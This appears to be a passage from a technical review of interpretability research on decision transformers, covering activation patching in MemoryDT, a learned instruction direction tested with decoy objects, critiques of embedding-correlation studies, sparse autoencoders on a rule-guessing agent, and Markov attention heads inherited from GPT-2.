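The link from S9 to S5 matters most for the turn because the model reads its action from S9. This link remains when the request changes, which suggests that the head retrieves the instruction in the same way whether the model is about to succeed or fail. However, this is only one head in one example, and attention maps are only descriptive.

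Joseph also looked at the output end of the network, where the MLPs push toward particular actions. For each MLP neuron, he took the dot product of the vector it writes and the learned vector for an action, a measure called congruence. With each successive layer, more neurons align with left, right or forward, and the alignment gets stronger. The later MLPs thus seem better placed to set the action logits directly.

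### Patching the instruction

Activation patching can test whether the instruction travels from S5 to S9. It requires two runs whose tokens line up one for one and differ as little as possible. For a trajectory, this means changing one observation and keeping everything else the same, including the actions. Joseph replaced the key in the first frame with a ball and left the four steps forward and the later frames unchanged. Both versions are ordinary situations in the game.

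He then measured the model's preference at the split by the left logit minus the right logit. One run is "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted one gives a third, patched value, and the score for that activation is

restored logit difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the copied activation changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. The clean value was −0.066, which makes left and right turns almost equally probable, and the corrupted value was −8.275, which makes a right turn nearly 4,000 times as probable as a left one. If copying one head's output moved the difference from −8.275 to −2, the score would be 6.275 / 8.209, or 0.76.

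Information from S5 moved "immediately" to S9. This agrees with the attention map and suggests that the information is not relayed through the frames in between.

It is less clear whether the network transfers the object's identity or the direction of the turn. S5 shows the targets as well as the instruction, so a model could in principle work out the turn at the start and carry "left" or "right" down the corridor. Replacing the key with a ball would change the transferred information in either case. But if "immediately" means in the first layer, the transfer happens before any MLP has processed the first frame, and an exclusive-or is hard to compute without one. The network therefore more likely copies the object's identity and combines it with the targets at S9, where they are in view again. Swapping the targets in S5 alone would help to decide between the two, although it would create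 a history that could never occur in the game.

The post describes this patch as having a request of 0, which is probably wrong. At that request the model turns right 88% of the time in the clean room, so it should not be undecided there. When the instruction is a ball, turning right leads to the matching object, which a model asked to fail should avoid. Both values fit a request of 0.90.

### Patching the request

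In the second experiment, Joseph kept the instruction the same and changed the requested return. The clean value was again −0.066, and the corrupted value was −5.096. He lists the requested returns as 0 for the clean run and 0.90 for the corrupted one, but for the same reason as before, these are probably reversed. A difference of −5.096 makes right about 163 times as probable as left. This is compatible with an 88% chance of turning right if most of the remaining 12% goes to the useless actions that the model favours at a requested return of 0.

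Here the scores were much harder to interpret, and information about the request seemed to come from several places. Copying the second layer's MLP output restored 0.87 of the difference, which would move the preference from −5.096 to about −0.72, but copying the third layer's MLP output restored nothing. Joseph found this weird and wondered whether he had made a mistake.

The two scores don't necessarily conflict, because the second MLP can affect the logits directly or through the third layer's attention heads, bypassing the third MLP. The congruence measurements make it a little surprising that the third MLP would have no role, but they measure what its neurons can write in general, while this patch tests how its output responds to one change of request.

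The request is awkward to patch because the same number appears at every timestep, as in Dynamic Obstacles, and Joseph's software also copies it into the padding. Changing only one copy would produce a sequence with contradictory requests, which never occurred in training, so he had to change all of them. The two runs therefore differ at every timestep from the first layer onward. The instruction could be traced from a single starting point, but any of the later tokens may have picked up the request from any of its copies.

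Patching also mixes the runs, because it puts a single activation computed under a request of 0.90 into a network where every other activation reflects a request of 0. Joseph acknowledges that such interventions take the model away from the situations it was trained on, so a strange score may come from the mixture rather than from how the model normally works.

When a commenter asked why the return-to-go wasn't just another input token, he agreed that it was, but said it predicts the actions unusually well because it comes from a labelled trajectory. He considered moving to models without the repeated label and had already trained behaviour-cloning models to study alongside MemoryDT.

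### The missing circuit

Joseph wrote that he had "no well understood circuits (yet)". He had located a transfer from S5 to S9 and one influential MLP, but had not worked out which heads and neurons together turn the instruction, the targets and the request into a choice. He planned to explain the main behaviours and then check the explanations with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) uses this method to find which components work together in a transformer trained on a memory task from psychology.

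A finished circuit would also have to be faithful. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines a circuit as faithful if the model still performs the task after researchers corrupt every connection outside the circuit.

No circuit analysis of MemoryDT seems to have been published since. Five months later, Bloom and Bailey found a direction in the observation embeddings that represents the instruction, but they did not examine the circuits that read it. They left those circuits, and how the model handles the requested return, to future work, and mentioned unpublished signs that the model detects separate ranges of requested return. Bloom later wrote a progress report to his funders on Manifund, a grant-making site, in which he disclosed several negative results from attempts to find circuits before that study. One reason he gave was that the model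 spreads its processing over many components, which makes a circuit hard to map. By the time of the report, he had moved to sparse autoencoders on language models.

The closest later work, *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, reports that small subnetworks are enough to store a memory and act on it in that recurrent reinforcement-learning agent. DreamerV3 keeps its memory in a state that it updates at every step, while MemoryDT uses attention to retrieve information from an earlier token, so the subnetworks give little indication of which MemoryDT heads retrieve the key or the ball.

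## What do the learned directions in embedding space represent?

Bloom and Bailey had no circuit for the turn at the split, so they studied a simpler part of MemoryDT, the vectors it adds together to represent each frame. These vectors are weights, so a researcher can compare them without running the model. Bloom and Bailey found a direction among them that separates "the instruction is a key" from "the instruction is a ball", and used it to predict which extra objects would make the model take the wrong turn.

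### A frame as a sum of vectors

MemoryDT has a learned vector of 256 numbers for every item that can appear in the agent's view, such as "key at (2,6)" or "green at (2,3)". The embedding of a frame is the sum of the vectors for the items in it:

Oₜ = Σ I(i, j, c) · f(i, j, c)

Here i is the column, j is the row and c is the object, colour or state. The item's vector is f(i, j, c), and I(i, j, c) is 1 if the item is in view and 0 if it isn't. Columns and rows count from 0 at the top left, and the agent always stands at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row. At the start of an episode, the instruction is immediately to its left at (2,6), and the two targets are at (1,2) and (5,2). If the instruction and the left target are both keys, the sum includes

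f(2, 6, key) + f(1, 2, key) + f(5, 2, ball)

along with vectors for the colours and the rest of the room.

The instruction object appears at (4,2) when the agent looks back from the split and at (0,5) if it turns early. These are separate items, and no single item represents the instruction, so any direction they share must come from training.

The sum also makes directions easy to analyse because a frame's dot product with any direction is the sum of its items' dot products with that direction. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly how much each object contributes. The encoding also supplies the ball directly, whereas a network that processes images would first have to detect it in earlier layers.

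### Finding the groups

Training changed some vectors far more than others. They all started with a length of about 0.32, and no weight decay was used to shrink them. Vectors for keys, balls and the colour green grew longest. Some of the longest are easy to understand, such as the one for a ball at (2,6), where the instruction first appears. Others are less obvious, such as the one for a ball at (0,6), where a ball appears only if the agent has moved it there.

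Bloom and Bailey first tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. This showed little of interest, so they compared the vectors in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They then used a clustering algorithm to place similar vectors next to each other.

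Two patterns stood out. The vectors for a key and a ball on the same square tend to point in opposite directions, while items that appear together tend to align. For example, the key at (1,2) and the ball at (5,2) have similar vectors, and from the starting square the agent sees both whenever the key is the left target. Some clusters made sense only after Bloom and Bailey worked out where the agent would have to be to see an object on each square:

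| What the object is | Square in the agent's view | Where the agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | (2,6) | at the start |
| Instruction | (4,2), (4,3) | looking back from the split |
| Instruction | (1,5), (0,5) | turning early |
| Targets | (1,2), (5,2) | at the start |
| Targets | (1,6), (5,6) | at the split, or looking back |

They then repeated the principal component analysis on one group at a time, so that the largest variation would be more likely to match whatever the group had in common. For the instruction group, they used keys and balls at (2,6), (4,2), (4,3) and (0,5). The first two components explain 85.12% of the variance. The first separates keys from balls at all of these squares, and this is the instruction direction. (Bloom and Bailey later say that it explains 60% of the variance by itself, but they mention six vectors there, while four squares with two objects each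 would make eight.)

To see how widely the direction applies, they took its dot product with the vector for a key or ball on every square of the view. The direction appears in many positions where the agent might see the instruction. Its strength varies from square to square, but the dot products for a key and a ball on the same square are usually similar in size and opposite in sign.

The second component is harder to interpret. It distinguishes the starting view from the look-back view, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. It also appears at (3,4), which does not fit that reading, and is almost absent at (4,3), where it should appear. The features a network learns need not be perpendicular to one another, as principal components must be, so a real second feature could be spread over several components.

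For the target group, the first two components explain 83.69% of the variance. The first represents which target is on which side as seen from the start, and the second represents the same arrangement as seen from the end of the corridor. The network therefore has a separate target direction for each of these two viewpoints, whereas a single instruction direction covers several viewpoints. Bloom and Bailey noticed a faint pattern in the similarities that hints at a more general target feature, and they suspect that longer training might have produced one.

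### Why opposites share a line

Opposite vectors are one way of fitting many features into a limited space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used small networks to study how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. The cost is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature vectors vᵢ of length 1, each with strength aᵢ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result of reading feature j along its own direction as

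reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

If two features have a dot product of 0.2 and both are present at strength 1, each has a measured strength of 1.2. The two features in an antipodal pair point in opposite directions along the same line, so their dot product is −1 and they would cancel completely if both were present at strength 1. A square cannot hold a key and a ball at the same time, so in normal play the key and ball features for that square never cancel, and sharing a line loses no information.

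This arrangement also appears in simpler networks. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small non-linear network to compress and restore 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, paired them as opposites when it had six to ten, and gave each feature its own dimension when it had twelve.

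Prieto and colleagues' main result is that interference between correlated features can help a network, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other. Training can therefore place correlated features close together, which is called anisotropic superposition. The usual account instead treats interference as noise that a network should keep small by spreading its features apart. MemoryDT's target vectors fit anisotropic superposition well. The key at (1,2) and the ball at (5,2) come from the same arrangement of the targets, and their vectors point in similar directions.

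It does not explain the instruction direction. There is only one instruction object, so a key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) never serve as the instruction in the same frame, yet their vectors align. Both call for the same turn at the split. Bloom and Bailey propose that vectors also align when their items call for similar actions, which they call semantic similarity. The instruction group seems to be better evidence for this than the target group. Bloom and Bailey don't know how the alignment arose during training. The direction may have formed first on the most common squares and then spread to the others, or it may be a weighted average of the random starting vectors.

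MemoryDT's 980 items outnumber its 256 dimensions, but this shortage of space may not have caused the opposite pairs. "Key or ball" is a single fact with two possible values, so a network with dimensions to spare might still represent it with one signed number.

### Adding two decoys

A direction found by clustering could be a by-product of training that later layers ignore. To test this, Bloom and Bailey used the instruction direction to predict the effect of frames the model had never received.

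If every key on an instruction square contributes +s along the direction and every ball contributes −s, a normal first frame with a key as the instruction has a total of s. Adding a decoy ball at (0,5) lowers the total to 0, and adding another at (4,2) lowers it to −s, the same total as a frame in which the instruction is a ball. One decoy should therefore produce half the effect of changing the instruction from a key to a ball, and two should produce the full effect, even though the original key is still there.

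They tested this on trajectories in which the agent walks forward four times and then chooses between left and right. They changed only the first frame, adding the decoys' object vectors without the colours that normally accompany them. They scored the change in the left-minus-right logit difference the same way as Joseph's patches, so 0 means the decoys had no effect and 1 means they had the same effect as replacing the real instruction with the other object. They tested eight cases, one for each combination of two instructions, two target arrangements and two requested returns (0.892 and 0).

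Two decoys scored between 0.80 and 0.90 in most cases, and 0.92 at best. Bloom and Bailey calculated each frame's dot product with the instruction direction and found that the two decoys shifted it less than the real replacement did, which may explain the shortfall.

Single decoys fitted the prediction less well. About half the time, one decoy had roughly half the effect of both together, as the arithmetic predicts, but in some cases it had almost none. The effect also differed between the two squares. In the room with a ball on the left and a key on the right, when the instruction was a ball and the request was 0, a key at (0,5) had 0.43 of the joint effect and a key at (4,2) had only 0.03. These add up to less than half of the joint effect, so the later layers do not simply respond in proportion to the total.

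Bloom and Bailey compare this with steering in language models, where researchers often add the difference between two activations rather than a single activation. The original instruction remains in the frame, so one decoy can do little more than cancel it. An edit needs to both cancel the original feature and supply the new one.

### Editing the direction itself

Each decoy adds a vector with components along many directions besides the instruction direction. Bloom and Bailey therefore edited the first frame's embedding along the instruction direction alone, over a range of values, and plotted the preference for left over right against the value. The curves closely resembled those from the decoy experiment in every room and at both requested returns. This is strong evidence that the direction has a causal effect on the preference, since nothing else in the frame had changed.

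Bloom and Bailey also make the stronger claim that the instruction feature "entirely explains" the decoys' effect, and support it by comparing the shapes of the curves. They do not report a more direct test, which would be to add the decoys and then restore the frame's original value along the instruction direction. If the model went back to its original choice, little of the decoys' effect could have come from their other components.

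The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same recordings but with a different kind of MLP. Two decoys came closer to the full effect there, and sometimes exceeded it. The key at (0,5) was again more effective than the key at (4,2), so the imbalance probably comes from the recordings rather than from chance in one training run.

Bloom and Bailey take the transfer as a sign that the decoys work through a meaningful property of the data rather than a flaw in one network. Later work by Stevinson and colleagues weakens that argument. They studied adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier gives the wrong answer, and found that interference between features is enough to make them possible. In their artificial task, the share of successful attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more alike.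 Since models trained on similar data can develop the same interference, transfer alone does not show whether the decoys work through a meaningful feature or a shared flaw. The better evidence in MemoryDT is that a person could predict the decoys from their meaning. For example, a ball at (0,5) would be the instruction if the agent had turned early.

From the starting square, though, only the object at (2,6) can be the instruction. A model that accounted for its viewpoint would ignore the decoys, but MemoryDT adds up the contributions of all the objects. Ignoring the decoys would require more complicated circuits, which Bloom and Bailey expect would be harder to interpret. They therefore consider MemoryDT a weak counterexample to the claim that more interpretable networks are also harder to fool.

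### The room where the choice doesn't flip

In most rooms, reversing the sign of the instruction direction reverses the model's choice, but not when the key is on the left, the ball is on the right and the requested return is 0.892. Joseph had earlier found that the model hesitated in this target arrangement before looking back at a key.

The correct rule multiplies two facts. Let k be +1 if the instruction is a key and −1 if it is a ball, and let t be +1 if the key is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The agent should turn left when k × t = +1 and right when k × t = −1. No weighted sum of the two facts can do this. Suppose the preference for left were

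c₀ + c₁k + c₂t

Left is correct for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so the preferences in those two rooms must both be positive, and they add up to 2c₀. Right is correct for the other two rooms, so the preferences there must both be negative, but they also add up to 2c₀, which cannot be both positive and negative. Each frame's embedding is a sum over its items, so it can supply k and t, but later layers have to combine them.

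MemoryDT's later layers only approximate the multiplication. Joseph's patching experiment gives an idea of the error, assuming its requested return was 0.90. With the key on the left, changing the instruction from a ball to a key moved the model from a firm preference for "right" to near indifference, although the correct answer was then "left". The instruction has a large effect in this room, but something else, perhaps a fixed preference for turning right, offsets it.

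This also limits what the decoy scores show. They compare the decoys with a real change of instruction, so decoys could score 0.90 in this room without changing the agent's turn.

The curves have different shapes in different rooms. When the instruction is a ball, the ball is on the left and the request is 0.892, the preference follows an S-shaped curve as the instruction value changes. When the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the request is 0, the curve looks closer to a straight line. Bloom and Bailey suggest that different mechanisms may use the direction in different situations. A single mechanism that levels off at high values might also produce both shapes.

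### What was seen, or what is pursued?

A direction that controls whether the agent walks to the key or the ball might seem to represent its goal. The experiments at a requested return of 0 are evidence against this. Consider two situations:

| Instruction | Requested return | Object the model should head for | Instruction direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.892 | key | key side |
| ball | 0 | key | ball side |

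The direction has opposite signs in the two rows because the frame's embedding depends only on what is in view, not on the requested return. If the direction represented the object the agent was pursuing, it would have the same sign in both. Editing it therefore changes the model's record of what the agent saw, which leads the agent to pursue a different object.

The direction encodes a fact about the room, but it groups squares by their role in the task rather than just listing visible objects. It treats keys on very different squares as the same instruction, apparently only because they affect the choice in the same way. The decision the network has to make has therefore shaped how it stores this fact.

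If MemoryDT also represents the object it is heading for, it must do so after combining the instruction, the targets and the requested return. One could look for a direction at the split whose sign follows the chosen object at both requested returns, and then edit it. Bloom and Bailey did not examine this, but the chosen object would fit their definition of a feature, which covers any property of the input, including which action is correct. The term's meaning varies across the field, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists linear directions, sparse-autoencoder dictionary elements and parts of circuits among its uses.

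### Correlating embedding statistics with scores

Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025), in *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, studied embeddings without editing them, to find out why an extra training loss inspired by curiosity seemed to improve Elastic Decision Transformers. These models vary how much history they use at each step so that they can combine good parts of mediocre trajectories.

The loss comes from random network distillation, in which one small network learns to match the output of another whose random weights never change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a poor match indicates that a situation is unfamiliar, and the agent gets a bonus for exploring it. An agent trained on fixed recordings can't explore, so the loss can only shape the model's internal vectors. Guiducci and colleagues compared a baseline with two variants, one that applies the loss to the observation embeddings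 and one that applies it to the transformer's outputs.

They trained the models on recordings of four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Performance is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, each tested in three rounds of 100 episodes. For the embedding analysis, they recorded the observation embeddings of the best model during one episode of up to 1,000 steps, and repeated this three times. From those vectors they calculated three statistics:

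- the covariance trace, which is the total variance over all dimensions
- the average length of the vectors
- the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, where a lower value means that they are closer to perpendicular

For each robot, they then reported the statistic that correlated most strongly with performance. The table gives those correlations for medium, their main data set. The last column shows the same calculation using their published averages for medium-replay, a second, noisier data set.

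| Robot | Statistic | Correlation, medium | Correlation, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | covariance trace | −0.907 | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | covariance trace | +0.850 | +0.25 |
| Hopper | cosine similarity | +0.658 | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | cosine similarity | −0.950 | −0.93 |

Guiducci and colleagues have too few data points to support their conclusion that each robot benefits from its own kind of embedding geometry and that this mechanistically explains the better scores. Each correlation in the medium column can be reproduced exactly from three points, one average for each model. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation of 0.950 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in five. Choosing the strongest of three statistics makes a high value even more likely. For Ant, the correlation changes sign on the second data set. The Walker2d result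 is the most consistent, but it also rests on three points each time.

The differences in performance are also small. On the medium data, Ant's scores range from 88.84 to 90.49, with standard deviations between 3.61 and 5.83 across the five training runs, so the ranking of the three models could easily change. Guiducci and colleagues report significant differences between the models' embeddings. For Ant's covariance trace, the p-value is 0.011, which is consistent with a test on nine measurements, three episodes from each of three models. Such a test can show that the three trained networks differ, but not that the extra loss caused the difference, because two baselines trained from different random seeds might differ just as much.

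The statistics provide little information about what an embedding represents. The covariance trace and the average length measure almost the same thing here. For the Ant baseline, the trace is 620.76 and the square of the average length, 24.92, is 621.0. If a network doubled all its embeddings and halved the weights applied to them, both statistics would change but its behaviour would not. None of the three statistics could reveal anything like the instruction direction, because they average over all the vectors regardless of which situations they correspond to.

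A related abstract, *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, presents the same framework in terms of cognition. It describes one variant as making embeddings more compact and the other as making them more perpendicular. The published averages are only partly consistent with this description. On the medium HalfCheetah data, the supposedly compact variant has a slightly larger covariance trace than the baseline (632.01 against 627.99), and the supposedly perpendicular variant raises the average cosine similarity between embeddings from 0.0270 to 0.0439.

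Earlier work in offline reinforcement learning shows that such correlations can mislead. Previous studies had linked poor performance in value-based agents to a fall in effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network uses in its last hidden layer. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined this link in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. Higher rank went with better performance when they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm on Atari games, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed when they included more models and a wider range of settings. Some changes, including an auxiliary loss, could raise the rank without necessarily improving performance.

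Guiducci and colleagues could test their explanation by changing the geometry directly. For example, they could train without the curiosity loss, add a penalty that makes Walker2d's embeddings more perpendicular, and check across many training runs whether the score rises. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), even a successful edit can have side effects on correlated features.

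### Sparse features in a rule-guessing agent

Bloom and Bailey did not expect their clustering method to work on a language model, because a word's vector combines many features and only the largest would determine which other words it is near. They suggested probes or sparse autoencoders instead. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since applied a sparse autoencoder to a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules.

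This agent is included as a comparison, not as another offline-RL sequence model. Its training began offline with imitation of successful moves in script-generated episodes, but this stage mainly taught it to produce valid moves. Afterward, it chose the exact scripted move only 43.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues then trained it for 10,000 episodes in the live game with an online reinforcement-learning algorithm, and its strategy for finding the rule came largely from this online stage.

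The agent has to sort nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides where each shape belongs:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| circle | 0 | 1 |
| star | 1 | 3 |
| square | 2 | 0 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent reads the board and up to eight earlier moves, each marked as accepted or rejected, but never receives the rule's name. Each shape's correct bucket differs between the two rules, so one move is enough to identify the rule. In one example, the agent puts a triangle in bucket 2. If the game rejects the move, the agent puts a triangle in bucket 3 next and follows rule 1 from then on. Its weights are fixed during these episodes, so the switch must depend on the history it reads.

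Tan and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder on activations from the positions where the agent chooses an object and a bucket. They then looked for dictionary directions that match a concept, such as "the chosen shape is a circle". A direction qualifies if the concept is present at least 80% of the times it is active. The recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which at least one qualifying direction is active, and the group precision is how often the concept is present when any of them is active:

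| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When any of the selected directions is active, the agent is choosing the corresponding bucket only about half the time. The dictionary is also very large (one of the directions shown is number 8,720, for activations of 256 numbers), so there are many candidates to select from. The result is also partly built into the method. The agent's chosen bucket is part of its action, some of the activations come from the position where it outputs that bucket, and the autoencoder's training loss includes a term for predicting the agent's action scores.

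Some single directions combine an action with the stage of the game or the rule in force. One is active when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing between two rules. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2, which only rule 1 allows. These directions are therefore more closely tied to the agent's next action than MemoryDT's instruction direction is.

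Tan and colleagues report no edits to these directions, so it is unknown whether the agent uses them. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), who applied sparse autoencoders to transformers that solve mazes, at least checked their features against a separate analysis of the circuits. Researchers could test the rule-guessing agent directly by suppressing the circle-to-bucket-1 direction on the first move and seeing whether the agent tries a different bucket.

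## What does a model pretrained on language bring to offline reinforcement learning?

The decision transformers in the previous sections started from random weights and learned only from recorded play. Others start from the weights of a language model. They are then trained on joint angles and torques, with no text, yet the text pretraining often makes them learn faster and score higher. The most specific explanation researchers have offered is that the benefit comes from three attention heads in the first layer.

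### From Wikipedia to walking robots

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the transformer layers of the language model GPT-2 and replaced the layers that handle words with new ones for returns-to-go, observations and actions. They then trained the whole network on recordings of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, the network averaged 80.1 over nine datasets, compared with 74.7 for an ordinary decision transformer. A much smaller model pretrained on Wikipedia articles, with three layers and one attention head per layer, averaged 78.3, so GPT-2's size explains little of the gain. A similar network pretrained to predict the pixels of images averaged only 3.7.

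The gain from pretraining on text shrinks under stricter measurement. Reid and colleagues copied the decision transformer's scores from Chen and colleagues and used early stopping, which requires testing the policy in the environment. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a rerun on 12 datasets with 20 random seeds, scored at the end of training. Wikipedia pretraining raised the average score only from 67.7 to 69.9, and about half of that gain came from a single Hopper dataset.

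The benefit also depends on how researchers use the pretrained weights. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested Reid and colleagues' method on two datasets from a simulated kitchen where rewards are rare. It scored 20.4 and 21.7, well below the ordinary decision transformer's 33.8 and 52.8. Their own method, LaMo, scored 46.6 and 64.2. LaMo freezes GPT-2's weights and learns a small correction to the attention weights, so only 0.7% of the transformer's parameters are trainable. It also uses small MLPs to read inputs and produce actions, and can include some further training on text.

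### The same input with different starting weights

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, compared GPT-2 before and after training on robot data. The activations changed a lot, but most of the weights changed little, which suggests that the pretrained weights already contained something useful. To test whether this was related to handling history, Takagi retrained the models with a context of one timestep, so that each action depended only on the current return-to-go and observation. The last column gives results for the usual 20-timestep context.

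| Robot (medium data) | GPT-2 weights, 1 step | Random weights, 1 step | Random weights, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.73 | −0.24 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Walker2d | 69.0 | 69.1 | 71.0 |

Takagi concludes that text pretraining gives the network "context-like information". On Hopper, pretraining may simply have made the network easier to train. Both one-step models received the same input, and the GPT-2 version found a good policy, so the input was sufficient and the randomly initialised network failed to learn from it. However, Takagi also found that the gradients from different training examples conflict more in the pretrained network, which usually makes training harder. The experiment used only one random seed, so the failure on Hopper could also be due to chance.

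### Markov heads

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the useful part among GPT-2's attention heads. They measured each head's importance by how far its zero ablation moved the predicted action:

importance of head i = ‖ã − ã₋ᵢ‖

Here ã is the action vector from the intact model and ã₋ᵢ is the one without head i. A head with a high score affects the action but doesn't necessarily improve it. A few of the 12 heads in the first layer had much higher scores than the rest, and Zhao and colleagues found that these heads all have the same unusual kind of weight matrix.

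A head computes its attention score between two token vectors x and y as x A yᵀ, where A = W^q(W^k)ᵀ is the product of its query and key weights. Zhao and colleagues call A a Markov matrix if it meets two conditions:

- every entry on the diagonal is positive
- the average size of the diagonal entries is more than r times the average size of the other entries, where r is a large threshold

A Markov head is a head whose A is a Markov matrix. This term is unrelated to the Markov matrix used elsewhere in mathematics, which is a table of transition probabilities. With r set to 8, heads 1, 5 and 10 (counting from 0) of the first layer were Markov heads both before and after fine-tuning.

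A large positive diagonal makes a token attend to itself. Suppose A has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and take x = (1, −2, 1) and y = (2, 1, −1). The score of x with itself is 2 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 12, because every term is a square and none cancel. The score of x with y is 2 × (2 − 2 − 1) = −2, because terms of opposite sign mostly cancel. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for independent random vectors with mean zero, a token's average score with itself is proportional to the sum of A's diagonal, and its average score with any other token is zero.

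When a decision transformer chooses an action, the latest token is the current observation, so a Markov head mostly passes on information about that observation. This would explain the head start if the robot's current state is nearly all the policy needs. GPT-2 already has heads that ignore the earlier tokens, which a randomly initialised network has to learn to do.

The assumption that the vectors are independent holds less well in practice. A walking robot's joints barely move between two timesteps, so consecutive observations have similar embeddings, and a Markov head should give them similar scores unless the timestep vectors separate them. Zhao and colleagues' attention maps show Markov heads attending mostly to the latest token both before and after fine-tuning, and are therefore better evidence than the proof.

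### Running robots and mazes

If Markov heads favour the present, they should help in tasks where the present is enough to choose an action and hurt in tasks that also require the past. Zhao and colleagues used locomotion for the first case and PointMaze for the second. In PointMaze, a point has to reach a goal in a maze, and it observes its own position and the goal's but not the walls. The table gives the average of their published scores over nine locomotion datasets (higher is better) and the number of steps needed in two mazes (lower is better). Their GPT-2 model is an implementation of LaMo.

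| Model | Locomotion score | Medium maze, steps | Large maze, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 75.3 | 158.7 | 195.3 |
| Decision transformer with GPT-2 weights | 77.9 | 188.0 | 257.3 |
| The same with mixture of attention | 79.0 | 146.3 | 203.0 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 79.3 | 236.3 | 288.0 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 74.6 | 134.0 | 162.0 |

GPT-2 weights improve the locomotion average by 2.6 points but make the agent about a third slower in the large maze. Nearly half of the locomotion gain comes from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where the score rises from 67.4 to 77.9.

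Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a mixture of attention, which lets the model turn individual heads up or down. A small gating layer reads the token vector e and gives each head a weight, and the weights add up to one:

y(e) = Σ Gᵢ(e) · headᵢ(e)

This brings the large-maze result close to the ordinary decision transformer's, and in the medium maze the new model is faster. The gates also move in the predicted direction. With a context of 50 steps, the three Markov heads get a total weight of 0.440 on Hopper and 0.167 in the large maze, compared with 0.25 if all 12 heads were weighted equally. Adding the same gates to a randomly initialised decision transformer leaves its locomotion average almost unchanged, at 75.1.

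To test whether the Markov heads cause the locomotion gain, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty during training that reduced the heads' total weight from 0.488 to 0.184. The score on Hopper-medium fell from 77.4 to 70.8, and the average over the nine datasets fell from 79.0 to 75.8, close to the ordinary decision transformer's. This experiment is the best evidence that the heads matter because it changes them directly, but it lacks a control. Penalising three other heads could show whether the lower scores come from suppressing Markov heads or from interfering with any part of a pretrained network.

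They also initialised decision transformers from two other models trained on text, GPT-J and the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. Neither model had Markov heads, and the resulting decision transformers averaged 75.7 and 75.5. This fits the explanation, but both models differ from GPT-2 in many other ways.

### Can fine-tuning remove a Markov head?

Zhao and colleagues write that fine-tuning preserves Markov heads and that they can "never be switched" to another kind. Their theorem is narrower. It assumes that the learning rate never exceeds η₀ and that no gradient is larger than B, so each training step moves an entry of A by at most η₀B. A Markov matrix then remains one for any number of steps K below the smaller of two limits:

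K < ρ/(r + 1) × (average off-diagonal size) / (η₀B)

K < (smallest diagonal entry) / (η₀B)

Here ρ is the margin by which the initial ratio exceeds r. The theorem gives a minimum lifetime, so it doesn't justify the word "never".

How long that lifetime is depends on the optimiser. Zhao and colleagues report a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, gradients of about 10⁻⁶ and off-diagonal entries of about 10⁻². If the initial ratio is 9, then ρ = 1 and the first limit is

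K < (1/9) × 10⁻² / 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 11 million steps

They fine-tuned for 100,000 steps, so this looks more than safe. But it assumes that each update equals the learning rate times the gradient, and their proof says that they used Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight with tiny gradients can still move by roughly the learning rate, 10⁻⁴, in a single step. The limit then becomes

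K < (1/9) × 10⁻² / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 11 steps

Training also updates W^q and W^k separately rather than their product, so even this figure is only a rough guide.

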